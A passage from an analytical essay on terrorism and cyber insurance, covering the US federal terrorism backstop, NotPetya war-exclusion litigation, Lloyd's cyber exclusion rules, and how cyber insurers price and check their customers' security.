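The Treasury pays $478.4 million. Because insurers' own payments for the year are below the $58.7 billion threshold, it must recover 140% of what it spent, or about $670 million. It adds a surcharge to all the listed kinds of policy, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. American businesses pay about $327 billion a year for these policies, so a firm with $100,000 of premiums would pay about $205 extra in total. After a much larger attack, the Treasury can choose how much to recover.

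The last rule caps payments once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion. Beyond that point, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays any more, and the Treasury decides how to divide the money among claims. Modellers' largest estimate of losses from a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack is $625 billion. If all of that were insured, policyholders would receive about 16 cents on the dollar.

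The $200 million trigger can leave a small insurer without federal help even when its losses far exceed its deductible. If one small insurer with a $10 million deductible has to pay all $150 million in losses from an attack, the Treasury contributes nothing, because the industry's total losses are below the trigger. The Federal Insurance Office finds that a significant number of small insurers could suffer losses above their deductibles but below the trigger, and have no private reinsurance for them.

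The Treasury tests the formula each year by giving insurers an imaginary attack and asking what they would pay. The 2025 scenario, set in Newark, New Jersey, produced results much like the example above. Large domestic insurers would lose $560 million and get nothing from the Treasury. Captives would lose $408 million, of which the Treasury would pay $276 million. The 2026 scenario, a combined physical and computer attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, would cost about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it in cyber losses. The Treasury would pay a third of that. In both cases, the Treasury would later recover all of its money through surcharges.

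### What businesses buy and what they pay

The share of policies with terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% in 2006. Recent figures depend heavily on what is counted. The table leaves out workers' compensation, which always includes terrorism, and captives, whose owners are in effect insuring themselves.

| Share that includes terrorism cover | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | About 80% | 76% |
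| Premiums | 63% | 56% |
| Total limits of property policies | 75% | 41% |
| Total limits of liability policies | 68% | 77% |

Most businesses have some terrorism cover, but most insured property, measured by value, now has none. The Federal Insurance Office cannot explain why. An advisory committee suggested that buyers may have moved between types of insurer instead of giving up cover. Some owners may also go uninsured because they expect the government to rescue them after an attack, which Trout calls charity hazard.

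Terrorism cover is no more common in large metropolitan areas, even though the danger is greatest there. In 2025, 50% of insured property value in 26 of these areas had terrorism cover, compared with 52% in the rest of the country.

Price is an unlikely explanation for most firms. When insurers charge for terrorism cover within a broader policy, the charge averages 2.3% to 2.8% of the premium. They charge nothing extra on policies that account for nearly a third of premiums. Terrorism cover within a broader policy cost an average of $27 per $1 million of limit in 2025. Separate terrorism policies, which tend to go to landmarks and other likely targets, cost $554 per $1 million when they qualified for the federal backstop, about an eightieth of the rate O'Hare faced after the attacks.

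### Renewal before the end of 2027

The Act expires on 31 December 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to renew it, according to *US House Passes Bill to Reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Both bills would extend the programme to 2034.

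The House bill would raise the smallest loss that the Treasury can certify from $5 million to $10 million in 2029, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. It would also give the Treasury 30 days after an attack to announce that it was considering certification, and another 90 days to decide. An amendment proposed in committee would have set the extension at five years and raised the trigger to $250 million. The Senate bill, as introduced, changed only the expiry date.

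At the end of September 2026 the House and Senate had not agreed on a single text, and insurers' trade groups were pressing them to do so before the end of the year (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*). The groups were in a hurry because a one-year policy that starts after 1 January 2027 will still be running when the Act expires. One trade association told the Treasury that insurers would begin to exclude terrorism from such policies. In earlier renewals, some buyers received "springing exclusions", clauses that cancel terrorism cover if the Act lapses. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism (2026), which business buyers formed just after the attacks, complains about these clauses.

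The Act lapsed at the end of 2014, and exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically. Crapo says that customers lost their cover at once and without notice. Congress restored the programme in January 2015.

### Did a price signal return?

The exclusions of 2002 removed protection but did not remove a price signal, and the same was probably true of the pollution exclusion of 1986. When insurers offered cover again, they usually charged for it, and they now had computer models to help set the price. These models have three uses.

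The simplest method is to draw a circle around an address and add up the insurer's cover for the buildings, contents and employees inside it. The total is the most the insurer could lose there, with no estimate of how likely that loss is. An insurer that already has too much cover on a street can use this total to decide to sell no more there.

A second kind calculates the damage at each distance from a particular attack, such as a truck bomb of a given size outside a given building, and the resulting claims. The Treasury asked a question of this sort in its Newark and Ashburn exercises.

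The third kind of model gives every imagined attack a probability. If a bomb at one tower has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and would cost $400 million, it contributes $40,000 to the insurer's average annual loss. The insurer can base a premium on the total for thousands of such attacks. The probabilities are the weak point, because large terrorist attacks are rare and the people who plan them can change their targets and methods. Hurricane modellers, by contrast, have a long record of storms to work from. Reinsurers told the Treasury in 2026 that the models had improved over the last few years but had not been transformed.

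Prices do vary by place. For workers' compensation, where insurers base rates partly on such models, the terrorism charge in 2025 ranged from 0.3% of the premium in Vermont to 19.0% in Washington, DC. Judging by the figures for separate policies, likely targets pay about 20 times the ordinary rate. An employer choosing between Washington and Vermont therefore learns something from the price, though probably little that it didn't already know.

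Owners of existing buildings need to know how much a precaution would lower their premiums. The Treasury publishes prices by place, industry and type of policy, but not by how well owners protect their buildings, so its figures cannot show whether guards or barriers earn a discount. There are reasons to expect any discount to be small.

The insurer may gain little from some precautions. Concrete barriers are easy to see, unlike a LoJack transmitter hidden in a car, and may only send the attacker to the building next door. If the same insurer covers both buildings, it has saved nothing. Measures that limit the damage, such as shatterproof glass, do not have this drawback.

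The backstop also weakens the signal. Suppose that stronger glass and walls would reduce the loss at the $400 million tower to $200 million. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, that saves an average of $20,000 a year, and an owner should be willing to spend up to that amount annually. The table shows how much of the saving each of the three insurers from the earlier example would receive if it covered the tower and had no other losses from the attack.

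| | Large insurer | Medium insurer | Captive insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays if the loss is $400 million | $400 million | $240 million | $81.6 million |
| Insurer pays if the loss is $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $41.6 million |
| Average saving to the insurer each year | $20,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The large insurer could afford a discount that reflects the full value of the work, but the other two could not, because the Treasury would receive four-fifths of the benefit. The later surcharge does not correct this, because businesses across the country pay it at the same rate, however well they protected themselves. It works like the flat-price fund in the chemical plant example, except that members pay after the accident. The effect is strongest for captives, which write a larger share of their cover in the big cities.

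Ordinary insurers take the federal backstop into account when they set prices. In workers' compensation, the industry's calculations of expected cost allow for it, so rates are probably lower than they would be otherwise. This makes cover more affordable, which was one of Congress's aims, but it also means that premiums understate the risk.

Owners have spent money on security since 2001, but no one has measured how much of that spending was due to insurance. Fear of another attack would have been reason enough for many of them.

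### Who should pay for the guarantee?

Britain faced the same problem earlier. In 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombings in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism losses. Member insurers pay it premiums, and it pays the British Treasury for a guarantee that covers claims if its own money runs out.

In Britain, buyers of terrorism cover pay for the government guarantee before an attack. In the United States, the guarantee costs nothing in advance, and businesses in general pay for it after an attack, whether or not they had terrorism cover. The British arrangement gives a better price signal because premiums can include the cost of government support.

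Charging for the guarantee may also leave more room for private reinsurers. A pool that builds up its own fund and pays for its guarantee has a reason to buy private protection, while an American insurer has no reason to pay a reinsurer for losses that the Treasury will cover for free. According to the Federal Insurance Office, Pool Re had about £2.85 billion of private reinsurance for its own risks in 2026, including £100 million from a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a large enough attack occurs. The French pool, GAREAT, had €2.3 billion of private protection.

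Critics of the American backstop say it has crowded out private reinsurance, and that reinsurers would have returned if the government had not provided the cover for free. The programme's supporters say there would hardly be a market without it.

Supporters of the backstop can point out that after cover disappeared and Congress acted, the share of policies with terrorism cover more than doubled in three years. The broker Aon credits the programme with an 80% fall in the price of terrorism cover for property. When the Act lapsed in 2014, the exclusions returned immediately. Reinsurers say the amount of reinsurance they now offer depends on the backstop.

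Much of this testimony comes from insurers, reinsurers, brokers and large buyers, who all benefit from free reinsurance. State insurance regulators, who have less to gain, agree that private insurers would not consistently provide enough cover on their own. But the Act gave insurers cheap protection and required them to offer cover at the same time, so the timing of the recovery does not show how much each contributed. Some of the recovery must have come from the requirement. Prices might also have fallen without any help as insurers rebuilt their capital and the attacks receded. The lapse of 2014 was too short to show what private reinsurers would have done.

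The critics' best evidence comes from the parts of the risk that the government has returned to insurers. The programme had no trigger at first. Congress set one at $50 million for 2006 and raised it in stages to $200 million by 2020, and insurers' deductibles have grown along with their premiums. The Treasury has seen no disruption as a result. It estimated the private reinsurance available for terrorism at $6 billion to $8 billion in both 2006 and 2014. For 2023, insurers other than captives reported buying $76.6 billion. Reinsurance has grown, but surely less than tenfold, because the figures are not really comparable. The early ones estimate what the market could supply, while the later one adds up every insurer's separate limits.

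Some insurers also sell terrorism policies that do not qualify for federal money. Excluding those sold by captives, these policies brought in $144 million in 2025, about 44% of all premiums for terrorism cover sold separately. They cost about $37,000 on average, compared with $13,000 for policies with federal backing, but they may have had higher limits, which the Treasury does not record. This private market operates without direct federal support, but it is small compared with the roughly $4 billion that insurers other than captives earned from terrorism cover that year.

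Many insurers exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where the law allows, and reinsurers sell little cover for them, even though the Treasury would pay 80% of insurers' losses above the deductible, as it would for other terrorist attacks. Crowding out cannot explain this. If insurers avoid these risks even with federal help, they are unlikely to take them on without it. Private reinsurers could probably cover more of the losses from ordinary bombs than they do now, but they show no sign of being ready to replace the government for the worst attacks.

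The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism, so no insurer has claimed under the Act and nobody knows how smoothly payment or recovery would go. Between 2003 and 2025, insurers other than captives earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums before expenses, roughly what a repeat of the 2001 attacks would cost. The 23 years without such an attack are weak evidence that this price was excessive, because even if the chance of one were one in 20 each year, a run that long would happen about three times in ten.

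## From silent cyber cover to written exclusions

Before 2001, insurers had covered terrorism without charging for it, and in June 2017 many were doing the same with computer attacks. That month, malicious software known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies in at least 64 countries. A widely quoted estimate puts the insured loss at about $3 billion. Much of this fell on property insurers, who had set their premiums with fires and storms in mind.

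Insurers responded with exclusions, as they had for pollution and terrorism. This time they were already selling separate cyber policies in a growing market, so many buyers could replace at least part of the cover they had lost.

### How old policies came to pay

Many large companies buy "all risks" property insurance, which pays for damage from any cause that the policy does not exclude. If a hacker switches off a furnace's cooling system and the factory burns down, the owner can claim for a fire, even if the insurer set its prices before furnaces were connected to the internet.

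Liability policies came to cover cyber losses in a different way. An American general liability policy usually covers the publication of material that violates somebody's privacy. When hackers stole card details from a shop, the shop could argue that the theft was also a publication, and ask its insurer to cover the customers' lawsuits against it.

In 2014 the Insurance Services Office issued exclusions for its standard policies to stop such claims. They removed cover for liability arising from the disclosure of confidential or personal information, and from the loss or corruption of electronic data. One version kept cover for bodily injury caused by lost or corrupted data. Under that version, if a lift fell because its control data had become corrupted, the building's owner could still claim for the passengers' injuries.

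These exclusions did nothing to property policies, which is where NotPetya did its damage.

### Merck and Mondelez

The drug company Merck used Ukrainian accounting software called M.E.Doc to send tax data to Ukraine's government. Attackers broke into the software's update system, and Merck's server in Ukraine automatically fetched the infected updates. On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the appeal ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The malware scrambled the machines' files and stopped production. Merck put the damage at about $1.4 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Appeals Court Affirms War Exclusion Does Not Apply to Cyber Attack*.

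Merck had 26 all-risks property policies with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Leung and colleagues trace the idea of "silent cyber" to NotPetya, although Merck's policies explicitly defined physical damage to include "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data". The policies did not mention cyber attacks by governments.

In August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" included any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm.

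A trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021, and the Appellate Division agreed in May 2023. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and it held that this one required military action. It looked at older disputes over similar wording. In one, a milk processing plant near Saigon had burned down after an aircraft dropped a parachute flare, and the exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation. In another, hijackers had blown up a Pan Am airliner, and the insurers had to pay. The trial judge also said that Merck's insurers had known for years that states were carrying out cyber attacks and had not changed their wording.

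The law firm Kennedys objects, in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, that the ruling depends on an arbitrary distinction between physical and cyber warfare. The objection has some merit, because the appeal court described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict" even though Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014 and the malware came through Ukrainian tax software. But the insurers' reading would have excluded even a minor peacetime intrusion by any unfriendly government, and few buyers could have guessed that from the words "hostile or warlike action".

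The eight insurers still disputing $699 million at the time of the appeal eventually settled, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. The snack company Mondelez had sued Zurich in Illinois over $100 million of NotPetya losses, in a case that Claims Journal (2022) described as another test of war exclusions. The two companies settled in 2022, before any judgment on the exclusion. The Merck judges had also declined to say which cyber attacks a war exclusion might cover, or who had launched NotPetya, so insurers who wanted certainty had to rewrite their policies.

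### Lloyd's makes insurers choose

In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, told them all to have plans to reduce their unintended cyber exposure. That July, Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate groups called syndicates sell insurance, went further and ordered syndicates either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them explicitly (Lloyd's, 2019). The order applied to property policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, including those for oil rigs, yachts, fine art and racehorses. Liability policies and reinsurance were to follow in stages.

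A syndicate could have complied by adding a sentence that promised to pay for cyber losses, but most insurers seem to have chosen to exclude them. The broker Lockton says nearly all property policies now exclude cyber-related losses, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says*. The credit rating agency Moody's found that reinsurers had broadly added cyber exclusions to their contracts with property insurers, so an insurer that kept the cover might have had to carry the risk alone.

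The order also defined cyber risk to include accidents, such as an employee deleting data by mistake, as well as attacks. An exclusion with a similar definition removes cover for ordinary computer failures, much as the 1986 pollution exclusion removed cover for household heaters.

The Lloyd's Market Association, the syndicates' trade body, drafted *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* that its members could use or amend. One of them, LMA5400, excludes cyber losses but still covers a fire or explosion that results from a computer fault, unless somebody caused the fault deliberately. Policies against a single danger needed no new wording, according to the Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021), because they pay whatever the cause. A flood policy, for example, would still pay if a hacker caused the flood.

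### How an exclusion can create a price

Suppose the owners of two equally valuable warehouses each pay $100,000 a year for all-risks property insurance. Staff run the first warehouse by hand, and software runs the second. Expected cyber losses are $1,000 a year at the first and $19,000 at the second. The insurer considers only walls, sprinklers and flood maps, so it charges both owners the same. If each premium includes an average of $10,000 for cyber losses, the owners are in a flat-price fund without knowing it. The second owner could halve its expected cyber loss by dividing its network so that an intruder cannot reach every machine, but it would still pay $100,000.

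Now suppose the property insurer excludes cyber losses and a cyber insurer offers to cover them. Before loadings, it quotes the two owners $1,000 and $19,000. Dividing the network saves the second owner $9,500 a year. The exclusion removes cover, but together with the separate policy it also creates a new price signal.

For this to happen, the cyber insurer must be able to see the precaution. It can see at least some precautions, because companies typically declare how they update their software when they buy cyber cover. The property insurer should also cut its premium by $10,000, or the owners will pay for the risk twice. If it never charged for silent cover, as was common, it has nothing to cut, and owners must start paying for something they used to get free.

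Firms may decide not to buy separate cyber cover. *The Cost of Losing Your Cool* (Warring, Kraatz-Dunkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of small American businesses have cyber insurance, and that the share in France is well below that. A firm that never asks for a quotation can't learn anything from the price of separate cover, even though it has lost the cover it had before.

Separating cyber risk also improved insurers' records. Lloyd's already had two accounting codes for stand-alone cyber policies, but it recorded silent cover under the policy's main risk, so a cyber loss on a factory policy counted as a factory loss. Once insurers moved the cover into stand-alone policies, Lloyd's could track cyber premiums and claims separately. Most pollution insurers lacked such records in the 1980s.

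Exclusions only partly explain the separate market for cyber insurance. Biener and colleagues were already studying cyber policies in 2015, four years before the Lloyd's order. The exclusions gave companies that had relied on their property insurance a reason to buy a cyber policy.

### Losses that neither policy covers

The division between the two policies left gaps. Overnight on 11 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and heated the fridges to about 50°C. Food spoiled, and some stores reported fires. Reuters counted about 350 affected stores, while France's finance minister put the number at about 700 out of 10,000. The president of the company that owns Intermarché, one of the chains, estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros. Intermarché said its insurance did not cover this type of incident.

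According to Lockton, property policies exclude losses with a cyber cause, and cyber policies often exclude physical damage. Brokers told Abbott and Howcroft (2026), in *Insurers*, that a cyber policy might pay for investigators and public relations advice, but typically not for the food. Stores that had fires may have a better chance of being paid because some property exclusions make an exception for fire, as Warring and colleagues note. The exception in LMA5400 would not help, since this was an attack. Cover for spoiled stock often depends on an optional extra or an equipment breakdown policy, either of which may have its own cyber exclusion.

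The broker Lockton sells specialist cover for this gap, with limits of up to £650 million, so it has an interest in publicising the gap. Businesses can buy back cover for physical damage if they know they have lost it, but many supermarkets evidently either did not know or did not buy it.

Supermarkets without this cover had a strong financial reason to protect their stock. Yet Danfoss, which made the controllers, said many were too old to receive security updates. In August the security firm Claroty had disclosed three flaws in a Danfoss controller, though investigators have not said whether the attackers used them. The stores seem to have underestimated the risk, like the plant owner who could pay for an accident but thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size. A quotation for spoilage cover might have prompted some of them to check their controllers.

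In the month before the attack, the cyber insurer Coalition found 1,506 exposed Danfoss control panels on the internet, 820 of them on French networks. It did not confirm that any belonged to the stores that were hit. If an insurer's policy excludes spoiled food, warning a shop about an exposed panel does not save the insurer money on that food.

Cyber policies also commonly exclude failures of the electricity grid or the internet. Such failures can cause losses for many policyholders at once, a problem that charging a separate premium does not solve. In September 2026, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics said that the most extreme cyber events exceed what private insurers can carry (Hinton 2026, in *Swiss Re*). They treated this as true by definition, so the claim does not establish how large an event private insurers could bear. Swiss Re would also benefit if governments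 took on the worst losses.

### Attacks backed by states

Fear of a single huge event also led insurers to narrow stand-alone cyber policies. In late 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association published four model exclusions for war and state-backed attacks. Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022) reported that insurers were slow to adopt them. In August 2022 Lloyd's told syndicates that every stand-alone cyber policy must have an exclusion of this kind, and the rule took effect in March 2023. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) restated Lloyd's reasoning that a state may attack specifically to disrupt another state, which could cause failures on a very large scale.

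Lloyd's let insurers write their own clauses, and several did, although Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, says it made one clause compulsory. The best-known model is the Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023). It excludes losses from war, and from a state's cyber operation that is "carried out as part of a war, or the immediate ..." or that "causes a state to become an impacted state". An impacted state is one that suffers major harm to its security or defence, or to its functioning through the loss of essential services such as banks, hospitals and utilities. Computers outside the impacted state stay covered unless the operation was part of a war. Exclusion No. 1 is much simpler and excludes losses from every cyber operation by a state.

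Lloyd's sorts the clauses into seven types. The table shows how the first four would apply to a company with computers in Ukraine and New Jersey, assuming that another state attacked Ukraine and that the policy would otherwise pay. Exclusion No. 4 matches the third type.

| What happened | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the company, outside a war | Excluded | Covered | Covered | Covered |
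| Ukraine badly disrupted, outside a war: loss in Ukraine | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ukraine badly disrupted, outside a war: loss in New Jersey | Excluded | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Attack part of a war: loss in Ukraine | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Attack part of a war: loss in New Jersey | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |

(Type 5 sets the threshold differently, by whether a state responds with force and whether the attack damages infrastructure widely. Types 6 and 7 are clauses that break the rule, with and without temporary permission.)

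If a company suffered Merck's losses today, its cover for New Jersey could therefore depend on whether a court regarded NotPetya as part of Russia's war with Ukraine. A Type 4 clause would avoid that question, but since January 2025 Lloyd's has barred syndicates from using one unless they grant the war cover clearly and separately.

The distinction matters in an Iranian case that Rosanes describes. In August 2026 American prosecutors unsealed charges against 17 people linked to Iran over intrusions into 144 universities, at least 42 companies and five government agencies. The campaign ran until at least December 2017. The private companies spent more than $20 million on investigation and repairs. That is far too little to cripple a state, so Rosanes expects that policies with the No. 4 wording would pay for similar attacks.

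That may be too optimistic now. American and Israeli forces struck Iran in February 2026, and hackers linked to Iran have since stepped up their attacks on American businesses. An insurer that could prove one of these attacks was part of a war could refuse even a small claim, because the war exclusion has no threshold of harm. A Type 4 clause would not help a victim in the United States, because the country would be one of the warring states.

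### Proving that a state was responsible

The burden of proof is on the insurer, but the Association's first version, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), lightened it. The main evidence was a statement by the government of the country where the damaged computer was. Until that government decided who was responsible, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference, and "no loss shall be paid". If the government took unreasonably long or could not decide, the insurer had to prove its case with other evidence. Merck reported its loss in July 2017, and the American and British authorities blamed Russia in 2018. Under this clause, Merck might have had to wait until then even to learn whether its insurers would pay.

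The 2023 version dropped the ban on payment. Insurer and customer must consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's statement. The new version also dropped a separate exclusion for retaliatory attacks among seven named countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Other insurers kept more of the old approach. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference when the government has not named an attacker. Some variants of the Association's clauses leave out the paragraph on attribution, according to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*.

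An insurer would hire investigators to compare the malicious code and the servers behind it with those used in earlier attacks, and look for indictments and official statements. Kroll's finding that Russia was "very likely" responsible might be enough for an ordinary civil court, which usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Government statements are less helpful than they seem, because governments often announce a conclusion but keep the intelligence secret.

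Even after a state has been named, the 2023 wording requires the insurer to show that the attackers acted at the state's direction or under its control. A criminal gang that a government merely tolerates would not meet that test. The insurer must also show that the attack was part of a war or did major harm to a state. Simmons & Simmons suggest that the insurer may pay for emergency help while it investigates and reserve the right to refuse the rest of the claim. The customer would then get its systems running again without knowing whether the insurer will pay for the lost business.

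No court appears to have ruled on the new clauses yet. The supermarket attack could lead to a test, since an underwriter told Reuters that state involvement would complicate the stores' cyber claims. Unless the attack was part of a war, an insurer using the No. 4 wording would have to argue that a rise in fridge temperatures in at most 7% of supermarkets did major harm to the functioning of France. That argument seems unlikely to succeed. Under Exclusion No. 1, the insurer would only have to prove that a state was responsible.

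Many cyber policies sold outside Lloyd's still have a war clause written before the Second World War, so an insurer relying on it would have to make much the same argument that Merck's insurers lost.

### War cover as a separate product

Insurers have begun to sell some of the excluded war cover separately. In May 2025 Markel offered up to $5 million per customer for indirect losses from an act of war, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2025). In April 2026 Canopius (2026) announced a policy for state-backed attacks during a physical conflict and, according to Milburn's *Canopius reveals cyber war protection for businesses* (2026), for those that cause significant disruption without a declared war. Reinsurance News reports on another policy, for American power, gas and water suppliers, that expressly covers attacks by hostile states, so payment is less likely to depend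 on a dispute over who attacked. In August 2026, Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* described a general return of cover for state-backed attacks.

Pricing this risk could be useful even though no company can prevent a war. NotPetya reached Merck's American machines from one server in Ukraine, and an insurer could charge less to a company that keeps its offices in such places on a separate network. The limits on offer are still small for a large company, and Merck's loss was 280 times Markel's limit.

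## Cyber insurers as judges of security: what their prices and conditions achieved

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped it would work like fire insurance, where owners install sprinklers to get a lower premium. Insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked and reward customers who took them. They could also update their terms every year, much faster than a government could write regulations. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount this history in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* and conclude that the market grew but did little to strengthen its customers' security.

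Trout judges cyber insurers more favorably, partly because they have collected enough in premiums overall to pay their claims. That is a real achievement with a new risk, but an insurer can do it without knowing which of its customers are careful.

### Premiums and claims since 2017

An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its earned premiums that it pays out in claims. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target, which leaves the rest for expenses and profit. American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya, and Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced such attacks well. But property insurers bore much of the cost of NotPetya, so the ratio for cyber policies is weak evidence of how well insurers had priced the risk.

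The table's premiums and policy counts up to 2024 come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. The 2025 figures come from the rating agency AM Best. The loss ratios come from NAIC, AM Best and the broker Aon, which do not all count the same insurers. The average premium is total premiums divided by the number of policies.

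| Year | Loss ratio | Premiums of US-based insurers | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.25 billion | $680 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.75 billion | $685 |
| 2021 | 66% | $4.83 billion | $1,288 |
| 2022 | About the 2019 level | $7.26 billion | $1,856 |
| 2023 | Below 48.7% | $7.25 billion | $1,659 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $7.08 billion | $1,621 |
| 2025 | 53.0% | $7.5 billion | About $1,600 |

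Much of the jump in 2020 came from ransomware, in which attackers scramble a company's files and demand money to restore them. According to NAIC's *Cyber Supplement 2020 Report*, the worst loss ratio among the 20 largest groups was 114.1%, so that group's claims exceeded its premiums. Insurers quickly raised prices. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

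*US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022) reports that claims grew almost as fast as premiums in 2021, and the loss ratio fell by only one point. Multiplying each year's loss ratio by its premiums gives claims of roughly $1.8 billion in 2020 and $3.2 billion in 2021. In 2022 the ratio returned to its 2019 level of 45%, according to ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*, but with premiums of $7.3 billion, claims were still about $3.3 billion. Insurers had recovered by charging more, while their customers' claims cost about as much as in 2021.

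The surge looks more like a lasting increase in the danger than a temporary shock. Trout blames it on the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home before their companies had made remote work secure, and says that loss ratios and premiums later returned to pre-pandemic levels. The pandemic surely contributed, but the loss ratio had already risen between 2017 and 2019, and the average premium in 2024 was still more than twice that of 2019. Larger policies may explain some of that difference.

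Since 2024, prices and claims have moved in opposite directions. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that by early 2026 insurers had cut prices for eight quarters in a row while the loss ratio rose. In *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026), an AM Best analyst contrasts this with the ransomware surge, when insurers raised prices immediately. Insurance Times (2026) reports that the broker Lockton found premiums down 11% in 2025 and incidents up 20%. Insurers with loss ratios below 50% had room to cut their prices, so part of the fall may have corrected earlier overcharging. But buyers would have been wrong to take lower prices as a sign that attacks were becoming rarer.

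AI may soon force prices up again. Clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Claims Journal, 2026). Marsh's head of cyber insurance for the United States and Canada attributed a significant number of these incidents to attackers' use of AI. Japan's biggest property insurers also reported a sharp jump in cyber claims, which *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) links to more sophisticated AI-driven attacks.

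If claims doubled for a whole year at 2025 prices, a loss ratio of 53% would become 106%, but Marsh's figures are too limited to support that forecast. A single widely exploited flaw could explain much of the difference between two fortnights, and not every incident leads to a claim.

### What insurers ask, and what they can check

A company that wants cyber cover usually has to fill in a long application form. The insurer asks whether the company encrypts its data, regularly installs software updates and has a plan for responding to an attack. The insurer also asks about multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

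A company can truthfully answer "yes" on an insurer's form and still have a weakness. It may encrypt its data badly, or require a second proof of identity for all but a few forgotten accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff say that many insurers still rely on forms because a more intrusive test would annoy customers and brokers, who could take their business elsewhere.

Insurers used to learn even less once the policy had begun. Participants in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), including cyber underwriters, said that insurers gathered little or no information about a customer between the start of a policy and its renewal. One participant argued that a company that had made no improvements in twelve months should pay more, because the risk would have changed.

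Some insurers now use outside scans to fill this gap. Their software searches a customer's internet-facing computers for exposed logins or outdated programs, much as an attacker would, and can repeat the search all year. An outside scan cannot show whether a company's backups work or whether every employee uses multi-factor login. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers have also formed partnerships with large cloud companies, which already hold much of the information insurers need.

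Insurers have good reason to prefer automatic checks, because few cyber customers pay enough for an expert to test their network. In 2025 the average premium was $2,287 for a primary cyber policy and $151 for cyber cover added to another policy, according to Risk & Insurance. More than half of the 4.7 million American cyber policies were add-ons. Pollution insurers could send an engineer to a landfill because the owner's premium covered the visit.

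Trout says that insurers have nevertheless agreed on some minimum requirements, including multi-factor login and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder. The change matters because an insurer that demands multi-factor login before it sells a policy can prevent an attack. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, an early study of the market, found insurers refusing to pay for losses caused by a failure to back up files, but that condition takes effect only after the damage.

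After the ransomware surge, insurers also sold less cover. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) describes higher deductibles and new sub-limits, which cap what a policy pays for one type of loss. For example, a $5 million policy might pay only $1 million after a ransomware attack. Both measures leave the customer bearing part of the loss, which gives it a reason to be careful, as with the partial cover in the chemical plant example.

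Some policies go further and exclude losses that result from a failure to maintain adequate security. This gives customers a strong motive to maintain it, but a company that overlooked one old account may turn out to be uninsured when it makes a claim. In 2024 American insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment and 9,941 with payment. The unpaid claims include losses below the deductible as well as refusals, so these figures do not show how often insurers enforce such exclusions.

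Many insurers also arrange for lawyers, technical investigators and negotiators to help after an attack. Negotiators can reduce ransom payments by 64% and avoid payment altogether in 70% of cases, according to figures from the security company Arctic Wolf cited by NAIC. This help reduces the cost of an attack but does not make one less likely.

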